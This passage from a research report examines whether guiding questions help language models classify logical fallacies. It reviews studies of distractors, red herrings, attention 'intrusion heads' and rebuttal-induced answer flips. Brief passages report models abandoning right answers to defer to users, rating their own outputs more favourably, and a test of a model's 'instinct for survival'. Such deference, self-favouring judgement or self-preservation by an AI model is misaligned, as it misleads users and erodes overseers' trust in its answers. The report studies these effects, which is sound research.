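The patterns gave a smaller and less consistent benefit outside LOGIC. Papadopulos and colleagues tested o4-mini on forum comments (REDDIT) and passages from American presidential debates (ELECDEBATE).

| Prompt | REDDIT accuracy | ELECDEBATE accuracy | ELECDEBATE macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 82.8 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Logical forms | 84.7 | 70.7 | 59.5 |
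| Patterns from LOGIC | 84.7 | 65.5 | 56.3 |
| Matching to patterns from LOGIC | 80.9 | 65.5 | 56.7 |
| Patterns from the same dataset | 83.8 | 74.1 | 64.9 |

On REDDIT, matching the text to a pattern gave an accuracy 1.9 points lower than the base prompt, a difference of only about two answers in a test set of at most 105 items. On ELECDEBATE, where emotional language makes up 62.5 percent of the test set, both prompts with LOGIC's patterns lowered accuracy but raised macro-F1 by more than five points. The patterns evidently improved results on some rarer fallacies but led to more errors on common ones. Whether this counts as harm depends on which errors matter to the user.

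Patterns from ELECDEBATE itself raised both measures, perhaps because they reflect how its annotators used the labels. Papadopulos and colleagues also applied patterns from the different datasets to parts of LOGIC and report accuracies between 83.7 and 90.8 percent. Those parts are easier because they contain fewer classes, and the researchers give no base-prompt accuracy for them, so the scores don't show how much the patterns helped.

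### Arguments that fit several patterns

An argument can also match more than one pattern. Papadopulos and colleagues asked o4-mini to rank the five patterns closest to each LOGIC text. The first pattern's fallacy was correct for 66.7 percent of the texts. The correct fallacy was among those of the first two patterns for 75.1 percent of the texts, and among those of all five for 88.5 percent.

In one of their examples, a doctor defends a treatment for acute pancreatitis on the grounds that it has been standard practice in the department for years, with satisfactory results. The gold label is irrelevant authority. o4-mini's first choice was a pattern for *ad populum*, in which something must be right because many people do it, and its second was a pattern for irrelevant authority. The first choice is reasonable. The argument could equally be an appeal to tradition, but LOGIC has no such class.

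The rise of 8.4 points at the second choice is better evidence of close alternatives than the full rise from 66.7 to 88.5 percent over five choices. A model with five attempts at thirteen classes will often include the gold label by luck, and a fourth or fifth choice may fit badly, so the full rise doesn't show that 22 percent of the texts are ambiguous. For texts with close alternatives, a guiding question that favours the second pattern could change the label without revealing anything new about the argument.

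*Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* found a similar problem in GPT-4's own definition of hasty generalization as a conclusion drawn from insufficient or biased evidence. That definition also covers many cases of *ad populum*, false analogy and the mistake of inferring a cause from the order of events, and GPT-4 tended to label such texts as hasty generalizations. The lending example ended with the same label under another name. Nothing in a question that asks only for the flaw favors a more specific answer.

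### Scaffolds on newer models

Given only the names of the fallacies, all six models in the study by Papadopulos and colleagues beat the 49 percent that gpt-4 reached on LOGIC with prompt ranking. But *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests of argument skills, reports that language models still struggle to classify schemes and fallacies. Its best score on LOGIC was 0.51, compared with 0.87 for detecting *ad hominem* attacks in online discussions. *ArgBench* also warns that the long instructions for fallacy classification may contribute to models running out of space for their answers. Adding three guiding questions and a ranking would make those instructions even longer.

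No one appears to have published a test of the counterargument, explanation and goal questions on models from late 2026. The nearest evidence is the August 2026 test of Claude Sonnet 5, which used no scaffold. The model flagged 24.1 percent of CoCoLoFa's valid comments and 37.6 percent of the matched arguments when the prompt listed the fallacies, so a good question could correct many errors. But the model also correctly cleared more than 60 percent of the matched arguments, and a question that presupposes a fallacy could make any of those answers wrong.

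## How irrelevant text changes a model's answer

In the two cases where added questions turned a right answer into a wrong one, Jeong and colleagues partly blamed unrelated topics that the counterargument questions had introduced. Two examples are too few to test that explanation, but other researchers have deliberately added irrelevant text to prompts and measured its effect on arithmetic, economics problems, document search and safety checks. Accuracy usually fell, sometimes by a lot, though in one study it hardly changed. None of these experiments involved fallacies, so their findings apply to guiding questions only by analogy.

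### Unrelated, off-point and misleading text

People call a text irrelevant when it is about another subject, when it is about the right subject but has no bearing on the answer, and sometimes when it supports a wrong answer. The table gives an example of each for the invented remark about Sam. In that remark, the speaker dismisses Sam's claim that a bank's lending terms are unfair by saying that students know nothing about money, so the right label is *ad hominem*.

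| Kind of text | Example | Relation to the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | There are five oceans on Earth. | Different subject |
| Off-point | Some students understand money. | Same subject, but no evidence about which fallacy this is |
| Misleading | The speaker judges all students without evidence. | Supports faulty generalization instead |

A distractor is text in a prompt, whether unrelated or off-point, that gives no evidence about the right answer. Misleading text pushes the model towards a particular answer, and even one sentence of it can have a large effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added short cues favouring one of two options, such as a remark that the user would prefer it. The models' choices shifted by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, although some shifts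 went against the cue.

The counterargument question in the lending example belongs with the off-point texts. It mentioned social stereotypes, which are related to the remark but don't show that the speaker attacked a person instead of a claim. If the word "stereotypes" also worked as a cue for faulty generalization, the question was misleading as well, so the two kinds of text can overlap. The drought question was arguably not a distractor, because regional differences were relevant to whether the author had picked his evidence selectively.

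Some counterarguments are relevant. Jeong and colleagues found that counterargument questions suited *ad populum* and strawman better than most other fallacies. This makes sense for a strawman, because the natural reply is to point out that the opponent never made the claim, which also identifies the fallacy.

### Irrelevant steps in worked examples

An early set of experiments put irrelevant text into worked examples. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave models three solved problems before a new one. Each solved problem came with a rationale, which is text that gives reasons for an answer. The researchers inserted extra steps into the rationales but left the questions and final answers correct.

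Some of the extra steps were true but irrelevant, such as a sentence about the Earth's five oceans in the middle of an addition. Others were relevant but false. The table shows GPT-3.5's percentage accuracy on addition in base 9, a number system without the digit 9. Each rationale had eight sound steps.

| Extra steps in each rationale | Irrelevant | False |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| 2 | 39.3 | 23.2 |
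| 4 | 30.3 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 26.6 | 6.0 |

Without any worked examples, GPT-3.5 got 7.2 percent right, so examples full of irrelevant steps were much better than none and those with false steps were slightly worse. Across all five groups of tasks, irrelevant steps lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.4 to 19.8 percentage points, and false steps lowered it by 2.2 to 40.4. The smallest drop from irrelevant steps was on questions about family relationships, where the extra text was often about genetics.

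The experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the rationales explained problems other than the one the model had to solve. A guiding question is about the text being classified, so it may affect the model's answer more. The experiments are still useful because they compare irrelevant and false reasoning under otherwise similar conditions. False steps hurt performance more on most of the tasks.

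### NoisyBench and its averages

In January 2026, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, introduced NoisyBench, which tests models on 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets. The datasets cover answering from documents, reasoning, tool use and "alignment", which here means tests of social bias and of how a model describes itself. Each question appears in four versions:

- with no distractor
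- with random documents
- with random chat history from other users
- with a "hard negative", a text that resembles the question but is not supposed to help

The researchers took the hard negatives for the document tasks from the original datasets and used Gemini-2.5-Pro to generate those for the reasoning and alignment tasks. They then discarded any that changed the correct answer or gave it away, which removed 2.7 percent of the data.

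All seven models they tested date from 2025. These are their average scores:

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
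| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Of the distractors, hard negatives lowered every model's score the most. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scored highest without distractors, lost 38 percent of its score and fell behind gpt-oss-120b. A high score on clean questions therefore did not mean that a model would handle distractors well.

The averages are harmonic means, which make the losses look larger than ordinary averages would. The harmonic mean of n scores is

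H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the scores. A single low score pulls it down sharply. The ordinary average of 90 and 10 is 50, but their harmonic mean is 18.

The paper's summary mentions a drop of up to 80 percent in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Most of that fall comes from one tool-use test, where its score dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. The losses are still serious with ordinary averages. The same model fell 45 percent, from 48.5 to 26.8, and Gemini-2.5-Pro fell 29 percent, from 80.2 to 57.0.

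The effects of irrelevant text also vary widely between tasks. With hard negatives as distractors, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents. Distractors are probably hard to recognise in the second test because the model already has to search several documents for the answer. A guiding question is probably also hard to recognise as a distractor, because the prompt presents it as help with the task.

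Some hard negatives may also be misleading, not just irrelevant. Lee and colleagues describe the hard negatives for one set of science questions as conflicting, and passages that closely resemble the right document can easily suggest a wrong answer. The drop from 77.8 to 48.0 therefore does not isolate the effect of irrelevant text.

In Lee and colleagues' results table, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on a test of social bias fell from 94.0 to 90.0 with random documents, 84.0 with random chat, and 60.5 with hard negatives. The paper cites the fall to 60.5 as evidence that random text is enough to make models misaligned, which doesn't match the table. Random chat did lower the score on another alignment test, about a model's instinct for survival, from 84.4 to 53.7.

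Lee and colleagues also found that as a distractor became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning before answering. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning was probably a response to the content. Adding more hard negatives, up to ten per question, made the models less certain of their answers. In a separate test with arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B attended more to the irrelevant words when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This correlation doesn't show that the attention caused the errors, because a model that is already confused might also attend to more of the prompt.

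Lee and colleagues tried several prompting and training remedies, but most did little to prevent these losses. Giving the models tools such as a document search and a calculator raised scores on clean questions but lowered them on questions with distractors. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early mistake carries over into later steps of a plan. The procedure for making guiding questions also has several steps, and a poor counterargument in the first step becomes the basis of a question in the next.

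### A red herring in an economics exam

NoisyBench measures final scores, which don't show whether a distractor made a model give up, contradict itself or reason well from a bad start. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, examined this with sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer and a worked solution. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem that included a red herring, an economics passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The passages have a median length of 37 words, in problems of about 226 words.

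Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request for a full explanation. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded the 45,402 usable responses. A second grader agreed with Grok 4.3 on 97.6 percent of a sample.

The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the thirty-eight models did worse, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by only 0.2 points. The most affected model lost 27.3 points. Models that reason at length by default were more accurate overall but still lost 11.4 points, compared with 13.9 for models with no reasoning mode. That difference in losses could easily be due to chance.

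When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, Grok 4.3 also graded the reasoning:

| Share of responses | Without the red herring | With the red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Includes an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |

The reasoning got worse by about as much as the answers, but the answers still followed from the reasoning nearly as often. At least 35 percent of responses to the red-herring problems must have been coherent but wrong, even if every correct response was coherent, compared with at least 24 percent for the clean problems. In fallacy classification, an irrelevant question could likewise lead a model to miss a personal attack and explain coherently why the remark is a faulty generalization. A reader who checked only whether the label matched the explanation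 would not notice the mistake.

Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer across the five attempts, so agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that an answer is right. Models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often when the red herring was present.

The red herring lowered accuracy most on problems that the models had rated as easy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the quarter rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference arose because 42 percent of the model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter had no correct answers even without the red herring, so their accuracy could not fall. The models also rated problems as slightly easier when the red herring was present, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

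Akimitsu's experiment is the closest of these to an off-point guiding question, because the added passage was short and on the same subject. But it had no version with a neutral passage of equal length, so some of the 12.3 points could come from adding any text at all. Solving a microeconomics problem also depends on an early choice, such as whether a budget limit matters, and a mistake there ruins every later step. Choosing between fallacy labels involves fewer steps but may depend just as much on what the model identifies first.

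### Safety judges that ignored irrelevant context

The clearest contrary result comes from classification, the kind of task this report covers. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models as safety judges, which read a user's request and decide whether it is safe or unsafe. Some requests contained recent slang or references to local events, so the researchers supplied a short note explaining the unfamiliar term. In another condition, they shuffled the notes so that each judge got an explanation of a term from a different request.

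The shuffled notes did not notably reduce performance on either dataset. The correct notes raised F1 by an average of 0.06 on the dataset of recent terms. The judges could therefore use relevant notes and mostly ignore irrelevant ones.

However, a misplaced note is easy to dismiss. If it defines a word that isn't in the request, the mismatch is obvious, whereas an off-point counterargument question is still about the right text. The result also covers only overall performance, which can hide changed answers because helpful and harmful changes can cancel out. Alloula and colleagues found that judges did change some answers, and that some judges consistently changed more than others. Nemotron-safety-guard, a model built for safety checks, changed its answers most in all four comparisons.

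Another explanation for the judges' steadiness is that they mostly stuck to what they had learned in training, whether or not the prompt gave them good reason to change. When Alloula and colleagues rewrote the definition of "unsafe", the judges changed about 5 percent of their answers on one dataset, although the new definitions required changes to more than 15 percent. When the researchers called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges followed the new definitions more than twice as well. A model that sticks as firmly to what it learned about *ad hominem* might resist an irrelevant question, but it might also ignore a relevant one.

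The judges also changed their answers more often on requests with rare words, probably because training had given them weaker expectations about such requests. Distractors might likewise cause more errors on uncommon fallacies than on well-known ones, but nobody has tested this.

### Shifts in one direction

Irrelevant text can bias a model's answers in one direction, rather than only adding noise. Wang and colleagues added random Wikipedia passages to yes-or-no questions about images, and in most combinations of model and dataset this lowered the share of "yes" answers. LLaVA was an exception on one dataset, where it answered "yes" more often.

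The effect grew when a preceding sentence described the passage as possibly related to the image. On one dataset, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3 percent of its answers when given the passage alone and 42.0 percent when given the sentence too. A scaffold's prompt similarly presents its questions as useful for the classification.

To describe the shift, Wang and colleagues measured a margin:

m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

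where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The margin is positive when the model favours "yes" and negative when it favours "no". With the irrelevant passage, the new margin was close to a straight-line function of the old one:

new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

For LLaVA on a test of whether objects appear in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, an old margin of 1.5 gives "yes" a probability of about 82 percent. The new margin is 0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05 = −0.225, so the answer becomes "no". An old margin of 4 becomes 1.15, and the answer stays "yes". The passage therefore shrinks the margin and shifts it towards "no", which mainly flips answers that were already close.

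Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. An attention head, a component that gathers information from other parts of the prompt, divides a fixed amount of attention across the prompt, so attention to the passage leaves less for the picture and the question. This would explain the shrinking, and the content of the passage would explain the push in one direction. They present this as an approximation and don't claim to have shown the cause.

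The findings fit the earlier suggestion that gpt-4 was nearly undecided in the lending example. If added text tends to push a model towards the same label regardless of content, three different questions could all have led to the label "faulty generalization". But a model that prefers "no" in questions about pictures may not have a similar preference when choosing among eight or thirteen fallacy labels. Wang and colleagues did find a roughly similar pattern in multiple-choice questions, though the straight line fitted less well in some cases.

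### Inside a model: "The capital of Germany is"

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked inside models to see how an irrelevant sentence weakens a correct answer. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which a model should complete with "Berlin". They put different sentences before it and measured how the logit of "Berlin" changed. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

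| Text placed before the sentence | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If no other logit changes, a fall of 1.1 in the logit for "Berlin" divides its odds by three, and a fall of 2.3 divides them by ten. The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as the false statement about Munich, but the false statement does more harm because it also raises a rival answer. The sentence about Paris gives no evidence about Germany, but it helps by showing what sort of answer is wanted.

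The other logits often change. Across a set of factual prompts, unrelated text lowered the right answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by 1.45 on average but lowered its lead over the closest rival by only 0.28, so most of the drop affected the rival too. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of text slightly raised both the logit and the lead.

A model keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. At "Germany", some components add information associated with the country, and the irrelevant sentence leaves this information largely intact. At "Computers", the same process adds information associated with computers, so the model now holds both.

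Attention heads carry information from one token to another. The model predicts the next word from the position of the last word, "is", and Kukreja and colleagues found heads that copy words such as "Computers" to that position. To test this, the researchers replaced the information at one source word while keeping the attention fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the replacement word. Some heads copied a blend of several words from the irrelevant sentence, weighted by the attention each word received.

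Other heads, in the middle layers, identify likely answers. They gave the irrelevant text only about 1 percent of their attention, compared with 19 to 27 percent for a sentence that contained the answer. So one part of a model can filter out irrelevant text fairly well while the text still affects the model's prediction through other parts.

**Why "Berlin" loses support.** The obvious guess is that the copied word "Computers" works against "Berlin". For the most part it does not. Kukreja and colleagues divided what the responsible heads add at the last word into two parts:

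head's output = P + U

P comes from the irrelevant sentence and U from everything else, mainly the sentence about Germany. P raised the scores of words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because U became weaker. The heads attended partly to the irrelevant sentence, and the information from the sentence about Germany contributed less to the right answer.

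**How to find intrusion heads.** Kukreja and colleagues call the heads most associated with this loss intrusion heads. They scored each head as follows:

score = average of a × max(0, D₀ − D₁)

a is the share of the head's attention from the last word that goes to the irrelevant sentence. D₀ is the head's direct support for the right answer without that sentence, and D₁ is the same support with the sentence included. The average is over many prompts, and "max" means that an increase in support counts as zero.

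If a head puts 30 percent of its attention on the irrelevant sentence and its support for "Berlin" falls from 0.8 to 0.5, its score for this prompt is the attention share times the drop in support, or 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The score is zero if the head doesn't attend to the sentence or if its support doesn't change, so a head that merely copies words doesn't get a high score.

The score finds heads where the two things occur together, which doesn't prove that the heads cause the fall. To test whether they do, the researchers replaced the outputs of the twenty highest-scoring heads with the outputs those heads produced when the prompt lacked the irrelevant sentence. After short irrelevant texts, this restored 93 percent of the lost logit in GPT-2 XL, 58 percent in Pythia, 24 percent in Llama and 18 percent in Mistral. The heads clearly contribute to the loss, but in Llama and Mistral most of it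 must come from elsewhere.

**What masking recovers.** Replacing outputs requires a clean copy of the prompt, which a user normally doesn't have. Kukreja and colleagues therefore also blocked the heads' attention from the last word to the added text, which they call masking. Because a head's attention always adds up to one, the blocked share moves to the rest of the prompt. If the inputs stay the same, the output becomes

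masked output = U / (1 − a)

With a = 0.25, masking removes the copied material (P) and multiplies what the head gets from the original sentence (U) by 1.33.

They chose about ten heads per model, roughly 1 percent of the total, and excluded those that also help a model use relevant text. Then they tested the same heads in four models on two sets of arithmetic problems with distractors and two sets of questions about documents. They measured the share of the loss that masking restored:

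recovery = (accuracy with masking − accuracy with the distractor) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with the distractor)

On one of the arithmetic sets, Mistral's accuracy fell from 66 percent on clean problems to 38 percent with a distractor. Masking raised it to 51 percent, which recovered 13 of the 28 lost points, or 46 percent. The average recovery over the four tasks was 57 percent. Masking a larger set of twenty heads recovered only 30 percent, probably because it included heads the model needs for useful text.

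The 57 percent figure is somewhat uncertain. It includes a 63 percent recovery on one set of medical questions, which fell to 45 percent when the researchers compared their methods under the same test conditions. The result for the arithmetic set in the example comes from only two models. The intervention also did surprisingly little on the short factual prompts where the researchers had found the heads. On those prompts, removing P and strengthening U in twenty heads multiplied the right answer's probability by at most 1.08 after a short irrelevant text. The benefit may build up over the many words of a longer answer, but the published results don't show whether it does.

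Masking also doesn't detect irrelevant text, so someone has to specify which part of the prompt to block. When the researchers masked both a helpful and an irrelevant sentence in the same prompt, the right answer became less likely in three of the five models.

### From "Berlin" to a fallacy label

The internal study by Kukreja and colleagues covers a narrow situation. It used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The largest in the main experiments has about eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. The factual prompts are short, and the right answer is a fact already stored in the model. By contrast, fallacy classification requires a chat model to read an argument and choose from a list of labels, and people sometimes disagree about the right choice.

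A guiding question also differs from a sentence about computers because the model is supposed to use the question. Blocking attention to such questions would remove the helpful ones as well as the misleading ones. However, Kukreja and colleagues found the same pattern when the irrelevant sentence was about the same country but a different fact, which is closer to an off-point question.

Two of their findings suggest how such a question might do harm. If attention to the question weakens what the model takes from the argument, even a question with no useful content could reduce support for *ad hominem*, which would matter mainly in close decisions. The intrusion heads also raised the scores of words related to the ones they copied, so the word "stereotypes" could favour one particular label by raising the score of "generalization" without any reasoning about the argument.

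Researchers could separate these effects by running the earlier comparison of hand-written questions on a chat model they can inspect and recording the logit of every label. If the logit for *ad hominem* fell no matter which question was added, that would indicate a general loss of support for the label. If the logit for faulty generalization rose only when the question mentioned stereotypes, that would suggest the mention acted as a cue for that label.

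## When a counterargument or rationale persuades a model of a wrong answer

An irrelevant sentence can change a model's answer, but a rationale can do more harm because it gives reasons for a particular wrong answer. Researchers have measured how often such text makes models switch away from right answers, how far it shifts the answer probabilities, and whether the models mention its influence. Most of this work uses general multiple-choice questions, and its counterarguments differ from those in scaffolds.

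### Disputing a text and disputing an answer

A counterargument in a scaffold disputes the text that the model has to classify. In studies of persuasion, a counterargument disputes the model's own answer, which makes it a rebuttal. For the invented remark that Sam is a student and students know nothing about money, the two might look like this:

| | Example | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterargument in a scaffold | Some students know a good deal about money. | The speaker's claim about students |
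| Rebuttal | This is a faulty generalization, because the speaker judges all students without evidence. | The label *ad hominem* |

Evidence about rebuttals applies only indirectly to scaffolds. A rebuttal argues for a specific wrong answer, but the remark about students' knowledge does not indicate which label to choose. A rebuttal also comes after the model has answered, so the model must either keep or change its answer. A classifier with a guiding question answers only once, so a harmful flip is a difference between the answers from two separate runs.

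The gap narrows when the model writing an augmentation has already guessed a label from the list of fallacies, because the guiding question can then become a mild argument for that label. Rebuttal studies give some idea of the effect a much stronger and more explicit argument could have.

### Arguments against a right answer

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandon a right answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. It used 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects.

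The experiment had two stages. The researchers began by telling a model to argue for a wrong option in one, three, five or ten sentences, and dropped the item if it refused. Then they opened a fresh session and asked the question normally. If the model answered correctly, they showed it the argument, with a note that this reasoning supported another choice, and asked again. The main measure is

answer flip rate = P(final answer is wrong | first answer was right)

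This is the harm rate from the earlier flip table, with a rebuttal in place of a scaffold.

The table shows each model's flip rate, averaged over the four lengths. For the "anonymous" column, the researchers did not say who wrote the argument, while for the next column they told the model that it had written the argument.

| Model | Anonymous | Model named as author | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
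| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

With anonymous arguments, flip rates ranged from 17.5 to 97.3 percent. Larger Qwen models were more stable than smaller ones, but size did not reliably predict stability across model families. For example, Llama-3.3-70B flipped nearly twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

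Argument length made little difference on average. The mean flip rate was 48.4 percent with one-sentence arguments and 50.2 percent with ten-sentence ones. The two smaller Qwen models flipped about ten percentage points more often with the longest arguments. GPT-5.1 flipped 3.8 percentage points less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

One sentence worked almost as well as ten, so much of the effect may have come from the suggestion that another answer was right. Every condition included an argument and the note introducing it, so the results don't show how often the models would have changed their answers if the researchers had simply asked again.

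The flip rate varied widely by subject. Averaged over all models and conditions, it was 20.9 percent for elementary mathematics and 80.8 percent for moral disputes. MMLU's questions on logical fallacies are among neither the ten most vulnerable subjects nor the ten most robust, so their flip rate must lie between 38.4 and 59.2 percent. Those are textbook questions with four options. A real comment with a dozen possible labels probably leaves more room for a plausible argument for a wrong label.

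Two design choices limit what we can conclude from these flip rates. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested only answers that were initially right, so a model with a high flip rate might accept any argument, good or bad, or it might also be unusually willing to correct its mistakes. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, and some models might have found the flaw in an argument with reasoning on.

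But reasoning doesn't always help. In a test of how models evaluate sources, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that impossible statistics swayed four models about as much as valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off. That test didn't include rebuttals, so it can't show what the flip rates would have been with reasoning on.

### The model as author of the argument

Naming the model as the author of the argument raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average. The argument was the same in both conditions, so the rise must come from the note about authorship. The effect was largest for the two smaller Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate was already close to its maximum without the note.

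Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that a model may defer to its own earlier output to stay consistent. Another possible reason is that the note, though true, left out that the researchers had instructed the model to defend a wrong option. Without that information, a model could reasonably treat the note as evidence that it had once reached a different answer by itself.

Without the note, models were only slightly more likely to be persuaded by their own arguments than by another model's. Ten-sentence arguments had a mean flip rate of 50.2 percent when the same model had written them and 48.6 percent when another model had. Which model wrote an argument still mattered somewhat, and the models that were hardest to sway tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. GPT-5.1 wrote the argument that changed the most models' answers on 24.4 percent of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B did so on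 only 3.7 percent. So if a strong model writes guiding questions for a weaker one, it may make fewer mistakes, but the weaker model could find those mistakes harder to resist.

Self-attribution is more likely to affect a scaffold that uses a multi-round prompt, where the model's preliminary analysis stays in the conversation while it chooses a label. If each step in Jeong and colleagues' method is a separate request, the classification prompt doesn't have to show who wrote the questions, and the effect may not arise.

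*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) supports this concern. Ten leading models often rated the same action or output higher when the conversation implied that they had produced it themselves. The bias was strongest for work the model had just generated. The tests covered code and actions on a computer, so applying the result to fallacies is an inference. But a model might be less likely to reject a wrong explanation it has just written than the same explanation from someone else.

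### Rebuttals to right and wrong answers

In an earlier study, *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested wrong answers as well as right ones. They gave eight models questions from five multiple-choice datasets, found cases in which two models disagreed, and challenged one model with the other's answer. The challenged model was originally right in about half of the cases, and the challenger was right in the rest.

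In one sample question, the model has to name the fallacy committed when someone answers an argument with "Yeah, right. Like that's ever going to happen." Llama 4 Maverick chose appeal to indignation. The rebuttal went through all four options and argued for "horse laugh", which means ridiculing an argument instead of answering it.

The researchers presented the competing answer in several ways. Sometimes it came as a follow-up message from a user, with or without reasons. In another condition, the model saw both answers in a single prompt and had to choose the more accurate one. These are averages over the eight models:

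| How the competing answer appeared | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| Follow-up with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is…" | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| "The answer should be…" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

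In every condition, the models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they weren't just accepting the latest argument. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered. Another model scored 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than the original argument when the challenged model changed its answer, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't.

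The most persuasive challenge, "The answer should be…", gave no reasons. It made models abandon three quarters of their right answers, far more than a full argument did. Much of that effect is probably deference to the user. A guiding question doesn't express the user's opinion about the label, so this part of the effect may not carry over to scaffolds.

Models distinguished good challenges from bad ones best when they judged both answers side by side. Seven of the eight models also accepted the competing answer less often side by side than after a follow-up with full reasoning. GPT-4o mini did the opposite, accepting it 46.1 percent of the time side by side and 37.6 percent after the follow-up.

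A classification prompt with guiding questions resembles the side-by-side condition because the model sees everything at once, but the prompt doesn't include an argument for each competing label. If all three questions point towards faulty generalization, the classifier has only the text itself as evidence for a different label.

Kim and Khashabi describe the difference in the last column as a net gain in accuracy, but this overstates the gain. If half of the answers are right at the start, the actual gain is half the difference, or about 10.6 points after a follow-up with full reasoning. At a starting accuracy of about 60 percent, the corrections and new errors cancel out, since 0.4 × 66.4 and 0.6 × 45.2 are nearly equal. A model that starts out more accurate would lose accuracy, even though every wrong answer in this experiment was followed by a correct rebuttal, which a scaffold can't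 guarantee.

### How far a hint moves an answer

Flip rates don't show how close a model was to changing its answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how a hint changes an answer's probability. They added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to MMLU questions, attributing others to a friend and a professor. The three models were small, with two to four billion parameters, and reasoned before answering. For each question, the researchers sampled 200 or 500 answers with each hint and the same number without a hint.

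They found that a hint adds a roughly constant amount, on average, to the suggested answer's log-odds:

log-odds(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

new log-odds = old log-odds + Δ

where p is the answer's probability and Δ is the shift caused by the hint. The average shift stayed about the same for starting probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. For the dog hint, it was about 2.4 in the Qwen model and 2.1 in the Gemma model.

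A shift of 2.4 multiplies the odds by about 11. The effect on the probability depends on where it starts:

| Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 |

The hint took probability from the other answers roughly in proportion, so their ratios to one another hardly changed. It follows that the suggested answer overtakes the leading one when

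Δ > log(p₁ / p₂)

where p₁ is the leading answer's original probability and p₂ that of the suggested answer. Suppose a classifier gives *ad hominem* a probability of 0.45 and faulty generalization 0.42. A shift of only 0.07 towards faulty generalization changes the label. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15, the shift has to exceed 1.67. The dog hint would be enough even then, raising faulty generalization to 0.66 and lowering *ad hominem* to 0.32.

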